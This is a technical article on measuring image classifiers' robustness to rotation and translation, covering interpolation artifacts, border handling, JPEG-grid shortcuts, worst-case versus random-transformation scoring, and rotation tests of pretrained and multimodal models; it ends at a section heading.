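A half-pixel shift shows how much detail interpolation can remove. Bilinear interpolation replaces each pixel with the average of two neighbours. For a grating with $k$ cycles across a 32-pixel image, this multiplies the amplitude by

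$$\tfrac12\left|1+e^{2\pi i k/32}\right|=\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{32}\right)$$

The grating keeps about 71% of its amplitude at 8 cycles and none at 16 cycles, where light and dark pixels alternate, so every average is the same grey. The table compares this averaging with a common version of bicubic interpolation, whose weights for a half-pixel shift are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16.

| Cycles per image | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
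|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude kept, bilinear | 92% | 71% | 38% | 0% |
| Amplitude kept, bicubic | 99% | 88% | 55% | 0% |

A half-pixel shift is therefore also a low-pass filter. This matters on CIFAR-10, where Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary network lost about 17 points of accuracy when they removed all frequencies beyond 11 cycles.

Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation, so they don't blur the image. Engstrom and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 with five equally spaced shifts along each axis, from −3 to 3 pixels. Two of the five, −1.5 and 1.5, are fractional, so 16 of the 25 combinations also blur the image. If a test needs fractional shifts, the phase factor for circular shifts moves every grating below 16 cycles by the exact distance without weakening it, provided the code treats the modes beyond 16 as negative frequencies. This method can cause ringing at sharp edges and at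 the seam between opposite sides.

Rotation is harder to do cleanly because the fractions $a$ and $b$ change from pixel to pixel, so some parts of the image stay sharp and others blur. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, 2022) measured how the interpolation method affects ResNet-18's accuracy. They rotated the CIFAR-10 test images through the full circle in one-degree steps and averaged the accuracy over all angles.

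| Rotations in training | Unrotated | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 35.1% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Random, nearest-neighbour | 85.5% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| Random, mixed interpolation | 92.4% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 82.7% |

For the network trained without rotations, the choice of method changed the result by almost 8 points. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gave the lowest score even though it doesn't blur, so jagged edges seem to do harm too. The network trained on nearest-neighbour rotations did best on nearest-neighbour test images, and mixing methods in training made the three scores more alike. (The mixed training rotated only some of the images, which probably explains its higher unrotated accuracy.)

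The differences can be much larger in worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle. One network, which first turned each image to a standard orientation, scored 34.6% with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 74.5% with bicubic. Studies should therefore name their interpolation method, especially since PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, rotates images with nearest-neighbour interpolation by default.

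Interpolating an image twice degrades it more than interpolating it once. When Gandikota and colleagues added the straightening step to a network already trained on rotated images, accuracy on unrotated images fell from 85.5% to 79.3%. They suggest this happened because the network had never seen doubly interpolated images, although the step may also have turned some pictures to unhelpful angles. Combining all the rotations, shifts and changes of size into a single coordinate formula avoids the problem, because the image is then interpolated once. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, do this when they repeatedly realign training images.

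If the original photograph is larger than the network's input, it is better to rotate it at full size and then shrink it, because shrinking would remove most of the detail lost to interpolation anyway. Low-pass filtering before the rotation also leaves less detail to lose. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) mentions low-pass filtering along with vignetting, which darkens the picture towards its edges, but reports that interpolation errors from resizing remained a problem even in high-resolution images. The unrotated comparison images need the same treatment as the rotated ones.

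### What to put at the border

No way of handling the border is free of side effects:

| Method | What happens to the content | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill | Corners or strips disappear | Black areas with sharp edges |
| Reflection | The same parts disappear | Mirrored copies of nearby content |
| Larger black canvas | Everything stays | A visible outline of the picture, which tilts or moves |
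| Circular mask | The corners disappear at every angle | A round edge that looks the same at every angle |
| Circular shift | Everything stays | A seam inside the picture |
| Crop shift | A strip disappears on one side | Real scene content on the other side |

A circular mask keeps the image's border the same at every rotation angle. Schmidt and Stober apply one to every image, in both training and testing. The largest circle that fits in a square covers 79% of it, so the mask removes about a fifth of the picture. A network that has never seen masked images may do worse because of the mask alone, so its score on rotated images should be compared with its score on masked, unrotated ones.

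Another option is to crop the rotated image to a central rectangle that contains none of the empty corners. The size of the largest such rectangle depends on the angle. For a square image rotated by 30°, it is 73% as wide as the original, so enlarging it to full size makes every object 37% bigger. A central square 71% as wide as the original fits at every angle. Using that square for all images, including unrotated ones, keeps the scale constant but discards half of each image.

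Shifting the crop window is the translation method most similar to turning a camera slightly. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) resizes each ImageNet photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and takes a crop of 224 by 224. Moving the crop window sideways by one pixel removes a column of pixels on one side and adds a new one on the other. The window can move up to 16 pixels in each direction from the centre. CIFAR-10 images have no such margin, because the network takes the full 32 by 32 pixels as input.

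Circular shifts are convenient because nothing enters or leaves the image, but they can't replace crop shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested a network designed to be completely invariant to circular shifts. For about a tenth of the images, a one-pixel crop shift could still change the network's internal features so much that they matched a different photograph better than the original.

### Engstrom and colleagues' border experiments

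In their main experiments, Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30°, shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, and filled the empty areas with black. To check whether accuracy fell because parts of the image had moved out of the frame, they padded the images with black so that the whole picture stayed in view, trained new networks on the padded images, and repeated the tests. The table gives worst-case accuracy for residual networks with standard training.

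| Dataset and border | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, black fill | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.8% | 83.4% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet, black fill | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.6% | 28.0% | 23.8% | 15.4% |

The networks still failed when the images kept all their content. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy under both rotation and translation was only 15.38%, about half the accuracy with black fill, so lost content can't be the main cause of the failures.

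But the canvas also makes the outline of the picture visible, so it doesn't isolate orientation and position. The outline was always upright during training, so a tilted one was new to the network. This may be why rotations hurt performance more on the canvas than with black fill in both datasets. With a circular mask, the outline would have looked the same at every angle.

The canvas seems to help with shifts on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 83.4%. That benefit depended on the standard training's random crops, which show the images in different positions. Without them, accuracy was 46.1% with black fill and 47.9% on the canvas. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports similar results for the two kinds of border, using rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels on small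 images. This doesn't hold on ImageNet.

In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues compared black fill with reflection on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on randomly rotated and shifted images with one kind of border or both, then tested each network on both kinds.

| Border in training | Random transformation, black | Random transformation, reflection | Worst case, black | Worst case, reflection |
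|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.1% | 87.7% | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Reflection | 88.4% | 91.1% | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Both | 91.0% | 91.3% | 57.0% | 52.6% |

Testing networks with a kind of border they had not been trained on lowered accuracy by about 3 points for a single random transformation and by 12 to 19 points in the worst case. These networks had therefore learned to handle rotated images with a particular kind of border more than rotation in general. Training on both kinds of border removed most of the drop. The worst-case scores call for some caution because the standard network scores 8.1% with black borders in this comparison but 2.8% in the main results, although the set-up was supposed to be the same.

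### Traces too faint to see

Processing can also leave patterns that people don't notice but networks can use. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated from upright. Rotation leaves black corners that would reveal the angle, so Woehrer cropped each rotated photograph to a rectangle without them. In a separate test with the corners left in, one network's average error fell from 1.24° to 0.86°, while another's stayed the same.

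Cropping didn't remove every clue to the angle of rotation. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid in the picture. Rotating the picture tilts the grid, which reveals the angle, except that the grid looks the same after every quarter turn. One network, trained on about 117,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, estimated the angle with an average error of 2.84°. When Woehrer saved the rotated test images again as high-quality JPEGs, which added an upright grid over the tilted one, the average error rose to 24.45°.

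Two controls identified the grid as the cue:

- Woehrer rotated pictures of pure noise, which have no upright orientation. Guessing would put 11.1% of the estimates within 5° of the correct angle, ignoring quarter turns. The same network managed 12.9% when the noise had no JPEG grid, but 42.1%, 78.1% and 96.1% as stronger compression made the grid more pronounced.
- Woehrer blurred photographs to suppress their own grid and added a new one at 20° to the content. Two networks followed the grid in 97% of the images, yet still chose the correct quarter turn in about 90%. They used the content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle.

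Not every network learned this shortcut. It was strong in networks that chose among 360 one-degree bins and had trained on at least 83,000 photographs. Most networks that predicted the angle as a continuous value gave nearly the same results after Woehrer re-saved the images. With only 1,474 training photographs, the effect was small for every network.

Woehrer's trace-free protocol makes two changes to how training images are prepared. It picks the interpolation method at random from bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos, and after rotating and cropping, it saves each image as a JPEG with a random quality setting between 40 and 90. Networks trained this way followed the misleading grid in at most 6% of cases, excluding the least reliable type, which predicted the angle as a single number. Adding a tilted grid to blurred photographs changed the share of estimates within 2° by between −1.3 and +0.6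 percentage points, compared with gains of 23 and 29 points for two networks trained without the protocol.

Interpolation leaves a regular pattern that image-forensics software can detect. To test whether networks used this pattern, Woehrer compared ordinary rotation with rotation at four times the resolution followed by downsampling by averaging, which leaves no such pattern at the scale of single pixels. The share of estimates within 2° differed between the two methods by −2.1 to +2.3 percentage points. All these networks had trained under the trace-free protocol, so a network trained with only one interpolation method might still depend on the pattern. The protocol also introduced its two changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

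Estimating angles doesn't help an ordinary classifier, so these experiments don't show that it uses the grid. It could still use the grid as a surface cue if some classes contain more rotated training images than others, as with the compression settings in the experiment by Stojnić and colleagues. A tilted grid might also lower accuracy by itself, because ordinary photographs don't have one. An easy way to check is to save the rotated and unrotated test images at the same JPEG quality and compare the results with those for unsaved arrays.

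### Controls for a rotation or translation test

1. **Rotate there and back.** Rotate each image by the test angle, then by the opposite angle, and measure accuracy on the result. The object is upright again, so any loss comes from processing. *Improving digital signal interpolation* (2011) used the same idea to compare interpolation methods, rotating and zooming a test pattern, reversing both steps and mapping the errors that remained. The control overstates the blur because it interpolates twice. Two half-pixel bilinear shifts, for example, leave 50% of the amplitude at 8 cycles, compared with 71% after one.
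2. **Apply the blur alone.** For a horizontal half-pixel shift, multiply the spectrum of the unshifted image by $\cos(\pi k/32)$, which blurs it equally without moving it. No single mask reproduces the uneven blur of a rotation, but an approximate match is possible because an ideal rotation keeps the total power at each distance from the spectrum's centre. Measure how much power each ring lost in the rotated images, using the same circular mask on both versions, and weaken the rings of the unrotated images by that amount.
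3. **Compare exact quarter turns with nearby angles.** Turning a square image by 90° only rearranges its pixels, with no interpolation or empty corners. Any drop at 90° therefore comes from the new orientation, and a further drop at 89° or 91° comes almost entirely from processing. Comparing 90° with 45° is less informative because the orientations differ so much. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, used eight rotations spaced 45° apart, four of which need interpolation and four of which don't, so an average over all eight mixes the two.
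4. **Compare whole-pixel with half-pixel shifts.** If only the half-pixel shifts reduce accuracy, blur is the likely cause. A drop under whole-pixel crop shifts can't come from interpolation. It may come from the new content at the edge or from aliasing inside the network, the distortion that arises when a layer samples its input too coarsely.
5. **Rotate images that have no natural upright.** Gandikota and colleagues rotated photographs of skin lesions, and a network trained without rotations still averaged 91.7%, down from 93.8%. On bird photographs, which do have an upright, another network fell from 77.4% to 53.5%. The small loss on skin lesions suggests that processing alone did little harm there, though the effect could be larger in 32-pixel images.

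The transformation also must not change the correct label. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that changes its prediction to 9 is right, and at 90° the digit is ambiguous even to a person. A quarter turn makes a left arrow on a road sign point up or down, which can change the instruction. But an insect photographed from above is the same insect at any angle, as Schmidt and Stober note. The allowed range of rotation should therefore depend on the classes. Rotations of up to 30° keep a 6 distinct from a 9, while a full circle is reasonable for skin lesions.

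A shift can change the correct label by moving the object out of the frame, most likely when the object is small and near the edge. Shifting the crop may also bring a different object into the frame on the other side. Shifman and Weiss avoided the problem by testing only images in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop. If a dataset has no object outlines, someone has to check the most extreme crops and exclude images in which the object is cut off, and should do this before seeing the classifier's predictions.

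## Scoring a classifier over many rotations and translations

A classifier can label a picture correctly when it is rotated by 10° and wrongly when it is rotated by 12°, so a result at one angle is weak evidence about nearby angles. Testing many rotations and shifts produces a table of predictions, with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. There are several ways to reduce that table to one number, and they can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

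### Four scores

Suppose the test set contains images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Let $f$ be the classifier and $T$ the allowed range of transformations, such as all rotations up to 30° in either direction. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy at a fixed angle or shift applies the same transformation $t$ to every image and counts the correct predictions:

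$$A(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Plotting $A(t)$ against the angle shows where accuracy starts to fall. Random-transformation accuracy gives each image one transformation drawn at random from $T$, so on average it equals the mean height of that plot:

$$A_{\text{rand}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[A(t)\big]$$

Consistency compares each new prediction with the prediction for the untransformed image, and ignores the correct label:

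$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x_i))=f(x_i)\big]$$

Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under every transformation tried:

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{t\in T}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The worst transformation can differ from image to image, so worst-case accuracy is never higher than the lowest point on the plot of $A(t)$ and can be far lower.

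The invented predictions below are for four pictures at four angles. Model B gives the same answer at every angle.

| Correct label | Model A, 0° | Model A, 10° | Model A, 20° | Model A, 30° | Model B, every angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Dog | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog |
| Ship | ship | truck | ship | ship | truck |
| Truck | truck | truck | truck | ship | ship |

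| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0° | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy at 30° | 50% | 50% |
| Random-transformation accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Consistency | 75% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 50% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B on ordinary pictures and on randomly rotated ones, but it classifies no picture correctly at all four angles. Model B gives each picture the same label at all four angles and is wrong half the time. Consistency means little unless accuracy is reported with it, because a program that answered "cat" to everything would also be 100% consistent.

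A prediction can only go from right to wrong if it changes, so the drop from ordinary accuracy to random-transformation accuracy is at most $1-C$. But accuracy can stay level even when many predictions change, because some go from wrong to right or from one wrong label to another.

Random-transformation accuracy is a suitable measure when someone might accidentally hold the camera slightly crooked. Worst-case accuracy is more suitable when someone can choose the angle deliberately, or when a single failure among many views of the same object would have serious consequences.

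### Standard networks on 775 transformations

Engstrom and colleagues measured both of these scores on the same networks, using rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10%. The largest shift was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. To find the worst case, they tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, all equally spaced, which gives $5\times5\times31=775$ versions of each image.

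The table gives accuracy for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a residual network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all with standard training. The borders are filled with black, so the worst-case accuracies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the black-fill figures from the previous section.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
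| Random shift | 98.61% | 88.54% | 73.24% |
| Random rotation | 95.68% | 75.36% | 67.90% |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of 25 shifts | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Worst of 31 rotations | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, how robust the network looks depends on the choice of score. Its accuracy drops by about 5 points under one random transformation and by 73 points under the worst of 775.

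Rotations did more harm than shifts on all three datasets. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one likely reason is the random cropping in standard training.

Testing rotations and shifts separately can miss a large share of the failures. On MNIST, the worst shift lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, the worst rotation by 28.3, and the worst combination of the two by 73.3. Even if no image failed both separate tests, those tests would account for only 37.8 of the 73.3 points. At least 35% of the digits were therefore classified correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone but misclassified under some combination of the two.

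In the same experiments, the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks depends on which score is used. The network adversarially trained against tiny pixel changes did slightly worse than the standard network under a random transformation (58.33% against 60.93%) but slightly better in the worst case (6.02% against 2.80%). On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 88.02% under random transformations but 1.20% in the worst case.

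### Why gradient search misses failures

Trying 775 versions of every image is slow, so Engstrom and colleagues also tested two faster searches. Worst-of-ten draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Gradient search starts from a random angle and shift, calculates which small change to them would raise the network's loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process 200 times. Researchers normally use gradient search to find adversarial pixel changes, and it works well for that purpose.

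| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

A lower worst-case accuracy means that the search found more failures. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps found about as many failures as a single random draw. Someone who used only gradient search would have reported a worst-case accuracy of 62.69% for a network whose accuracy under grid search is 2.80%.

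The cause is the shape of the loss as a function of angle and shift. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted it for individual images, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. For example, an image's loss might rise to a small peak at 8°, fall, and then rise to a high peak at 22°, where the network gives the wrong label. A gradient search that starts at 4° climbs to 8° and stops, because any small step from there lowers the loss. The network still gives the right label at 8°, so the search misses the error at 22°. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and gives little guidance on which way to search.

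When a search changes individual pixels instead, the local maxima of the loss tend to have similar values, so it hardly matters which one the search finds. A search over rotations and translations also probably gets stuck more easily, because it can vary only the angle and the two shifts, while a pixel search can vary thousands of values.

The angles at which a network fails are similarly scattered. On ImageNet, many images were misclassified at several separate groups of angles, with correct predictions in between. Testing only −30° and 30° can therefore miss failures between them, even if larger rotations are harder on average.

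The gradient result may partly reflect how this particular search was run. If its steps had been small enough to raise the loss reliably, it should have found more failures than a random draw. It also used only one starting point per image. Many restarts would help, but each step requires a gradient as well as a prediction, and a grid search is practical with only three numbers to vary.

### Failures cluster in certain images

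Ten random tries left 20.13% of CIFAR-10 images correct. A single try leaves 60.93%, so if every image were equally vulnerable, ten independent tries would leave

$$0.6093^{10}\approx0.007$$

or 0.7%. The real figure is almost 30 times as high. The ten draws for an image are independent of each other, so the explanation must be that images differ. Let $p_i$ be the share of transformations under which the network classifies image $i$ correctly. Then one try leaves the average of $p_i$, and ten tries leave the average of $p_i^{10}$:

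$$\frac1n\sum_i p_i^{10}\;\ge\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big)^{10}$$

The two sides are equal only if all images have the same $p_i$. A large difference means that some images fail at many angles and others at almost none.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after one random try | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| After ten, if all images were equally vulnerable | 55.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
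| After ten, measured | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |

Some of this clustering is trivial, because a quarter of the ImageNet photographs are misclassified even before rotation. But if those images always failed and the rest were equally vulnerable, only about 12% of ImageNet images and 1.4% of CIFAR-10 images would be classified correctly in all ten tries, still far below the measured values. So among the images that a network normally classifies correctly, some are much more fragile than others.

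Engstrom and colleagues also counted how many transformations in the grid make the network misclassify each image. Most images had only a few, but the network misclassified a sizeable minority of images under at least 20% of the transformations. On MNIST, that minority was about a tenth of the digits the network normally gets right.

Ten random transformations will usually find an error if many transformations of an image fool the classifier, but will usually miss it if only a few do. If 20% of them fool the classifier, ten tries have an 89% chance of finding one. If only 1% do, the chance is 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 tries. This is why worst-of-ten accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 17 points higher than grid accuracy.

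### What a worst-case score has to state

Adding a transformation to the test can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so 40% over ten tries is a different result from 40% over 775. A worst-case score is hard to interpret without the range, the grid spacing and the number of tries. Random-transformation accuracy also depends on the range, and on how the experimenter draws from it. Drawing every angle with equal probability gives more large rotations than drawing from a bell curve centered on upright. More draws make the estimate more precise but don't change its expected value.

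Every measured worst-case score is an upper bound on the true one, because the classifier can also fail between grid points. The angles in the 775-point grid are 2° apart, but the ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart, so the true worst case on ImageNet may be well below 31.42%. One way to check whether a grid is too coarse is to halve its spacing, rerun the test and see whether the score falls noticeably.

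It also helps to publish the predictions for every image and transformation, or at least the number of failures per image. Anyone can then calculate all four scores, for any smaller range, without running the network again.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Before researchers fixed a range and counted failures, they asked how far they could move an image before its label changed. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, defined an image's invariance score as the size of the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's prediction:

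$$\Delta(x;f)=\min_{\tau}\frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|x\|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tau(x))\neq f(x)$$

Here $e$ is the transformation that does nothing, $d$ is a distance between transformations, and $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image. A higher score means that the image can move further before its label changes. Averaging the scores of many images gives a score for the classifier.

Combining degrees of rotation with pixels of translation needs a common unit. The obvious choice is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and the transformed image, but that stops growing too early. Once a thin digit no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further leaves the difference the same. Fawzi and Frossard instead measured the length of the shortest route between the two images, adding up the small pixel changes along the way:

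$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\Big\|\frac{d}{ds}\,x_{\gamma(s)}\Big\|\,ds$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is a gradual path from the original image to the transformed one, and $x_{\gamma(s)}$ is the image at point $s$ along it. To find the minimum, the method lays a grid over the transformations and works outwards from the original image, always visiting the nearest unvisited point. It stops at the first point where the prediction changes.

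| MNIST | Linear SVM | SVM with curved boundaries | Convolutional network | Scattering classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, rotation and size | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A support vector machine (SVM) is an older kind of classifier, trained here directly on pixels. The scattering classifier uses fixed filters designed to be stable when an image deforms. Its error is almost the same as the convolutional network's, but it tolerates clearly larger shifts. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its invariance score. Even so, for images with average or below-average scores, the transformed image that changed the three-layer network's prediction was hard to tell from the original.

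The grid for these scores sampled rotations every 9°, so the method could miss the narrow failures that Engstrom and colleagues later found. The computation also grows very quickly with the number of parameters. The ManiFool algorithm in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) avoids the grid by following the gradient towards the point where the label changes, while keeping every intermediate image a transformed copy of the original. It is faster for complex transformations, but on a surface with many low peaks it is not guaranteed to find the smallest transformation that changes the label.

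The two approaches can be combined when there is only one parameter. Suppose an experimenter records the smallest angle that causes an error for each image the network classifies correctly when upright. The share of all test images with a smallest angle above 10° is then the worst-case accuracy for a range of 10°. One search gives the worst-case accuracy for every range, which an average invariance score doesn't show.

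### Accuracy by angle for current pretrained networks

Most image classifiers now start from a large pretrained network. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured three such networks on ImageNet as baselines for their method. The table gives accuracy when each photograph is rotated randomly within the stated range.

| Network | Upright | Within 15° | Within 30° | Within 45° | Within 60° |
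|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.7% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | 84.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 70.7% |

These averages understate how much the larger angles hurt, because each range includes all the smaller rotations. If every angle is equally likely, the accuracy for rotations between 45° and 60° is

$$\frac{60\,A_{60}-45\,A_{45}}{15}$$

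where $A_{60}$ and $A_{45}$ are the averages for the two ranges. This gives about 66% for ViT-B/16, 76% for DINOv2 and 63% for ResNet-50, with an uncertainty of roughly a point. So DINOv2 loses about 8 points at these angles and the other two lose about 15.

Over the same 30° range, Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 8.1 points, while Rahman and colleagues' lost 2.8. The architecture is the same, so the difference must come from training or image processing. Rahman and colleagues' ImageNet training recipe includes RandAugment, a random mix of alterations that normally includes rotation, which may explain much of the difference.

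These numbers are not worst-case scores. The older ResNet-50 had 67.90% accuracy under random rotations but 44.98% under the worst of 31 rotations, so a model can lose little accuracy on average and still lose much more in the worst case.

Rahman and colleagues also report an invariance error, which compares the probabilities a network assigns to all the labels before and after rotation. Like consistency, it can be computed without the correct labels, but it also detects changes in confidence that don't change the predicted label. For rotations within 30°, ResNet-50 was more stable than ViT-B/16 by this measure, although ViT-B/16 was more accurate on the rotated photographs. DINOv2 was the best in both stability and accuracy.

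The order of the networks changes again on SI-Score, a test set made by pasting cut-out ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 scored 48.0% on rotated objects and ViT-B/16 scored 38.8%. These scores are much lower than those on rotated photographs, but rotation is only one reason, because an object on an unfamiliar background is harder to recognise even when upright. Measuring the effect of rotation therefore requires comparing these scores with accuracy on upright pasted objects.

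Singhal and colleagues link the weakness of networks such as CLIP on rotated images partly to how people take photographs. Photographers mostly hold the camera level, so pictures from the internet contain few sideways objects. If this is right, networks should do better on subjects that people photograph from all angles. The small loss on skin lesions in the previous section fits this explanation.

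The networks whose internal features change least may not have the most stable accuracy. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated written characters and measured how similar a network's features stayed to those of the upright character. Among four image encoders, a larger version of DINOv2 had the features that changed most, and SigLIP was among the two whose features changed least. Yet DINOv2-Base had the most stable accuracy on ImageNet. A network's features can change a lot with the angle and still separate cats from dogs, and the label depends on that separation.

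### Rotation tests of multimodal models

Researchers have asked language models that accept images three kinds of questions about rotated pictures: what the object is, how far the picture is rotated, and whether one picture is a rotated copy of another. Only the first tests invariance. A model whose representation was perfectly invariant to rotation would have discarded the angle, so it couldn't tell how far a picture was rotated, even though it would name every object correctly.

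Qiu and colleagues tested both object naming and picture comparison, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. The table gives accuracy for two of the four styles. The naming task had seven options, so guessing would score about 14%. In the comparison task, the model answered yes or no to whether rotating the first picture could produce the second, so guessing would score 50%.

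| Model | Naming, photos | Naming, sketches | Comparing, photos | Comparing, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 94.5% | 99.5% | 92.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 97.5% | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 96.5% | 77.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 96.0% | 64.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 94.5% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 96.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% |

The model saw the upright original next to the rotated copy and could have taken its answer from the original. The naming scores suggest near-perfect invariance, but they may not show that the model recognized the rotated copy. A proper test of recognition would show the rotated copy alone.

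The low comparison scores come from models that nearly always answered no. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every pair of different photographs but also 99.5% of the true rotated pairs, so its average score was about 50%. High scores are also easy to explain, because the wrong pairs showed different pictures and a model could often answer correctly by noticing that one showed a dog and the other a guitar. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where recognizing the subject helps less, GPT-5.2 scored 75.6% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 76.9%.

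Naming the rotation is harder for these models. In *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025), models chose whether a picture was rotated counterclockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The table gives the share of 50 pictures that each model got right without extra hints.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
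| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

Averaged over the two sideways positions, GPT-5 got 50% right, o3 about 47% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 45%. These scores are close to what a model would get by detecting that a picture is sideways and then guessing the direction. An experiment with the older GPT-4o supports this interpretation. When asked only for the direction of a quarter turn, it answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of 300 counterclockwise pictures and 259 of 300 clockwise ones.

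Three evaluators set the human baseline, and Niu and colleagues discarded any picture that at least two of them got wrong. This inflates the human scores somewhat, but it can't explain a difference of about 50 points.

Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. On sideways pictures, whenever its accuracy rose at 90° or 270°, it fell at the other angle. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy rose to 71% and 74% on the two sideways positions when it received the picture in four orientations at once and was told to find the upright one and work backwards from it.

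A newer benchmark, *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 models, including GPT-5.4, the most recent in any of these tests. It uses objects on a turntable, which brings new sides into view, so its results don't carry over directly to pictures rotated in their own plane. GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time about whether an object had turned. When it had to say whether the turn was small, medium or large, it scored 53.1%, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing.

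When Wang and colleagues asked three open models for an exact angle of rotation, at least 91.8% of the answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, and this hardly changed when they removed the pictures. The models' internal features still contained some information about the rotation that the answers lacked. A linear formula fitted to those features estimated the rough size of the rotation better than the models' answers did.

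## Why a one-pixel shift can change the prediction

In some tests, shifting an image by one pixel changes a modern convolutional network's prediction almost 30% of the time, even though the network's design should make an object's position irrelevant. When the image shifts, each convolutional layer's map of responses shifts with it, and many networks finish by averaging each map over all positions. Kunihiko Fukushima made a similar argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

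### The proof, and the step that breaks it

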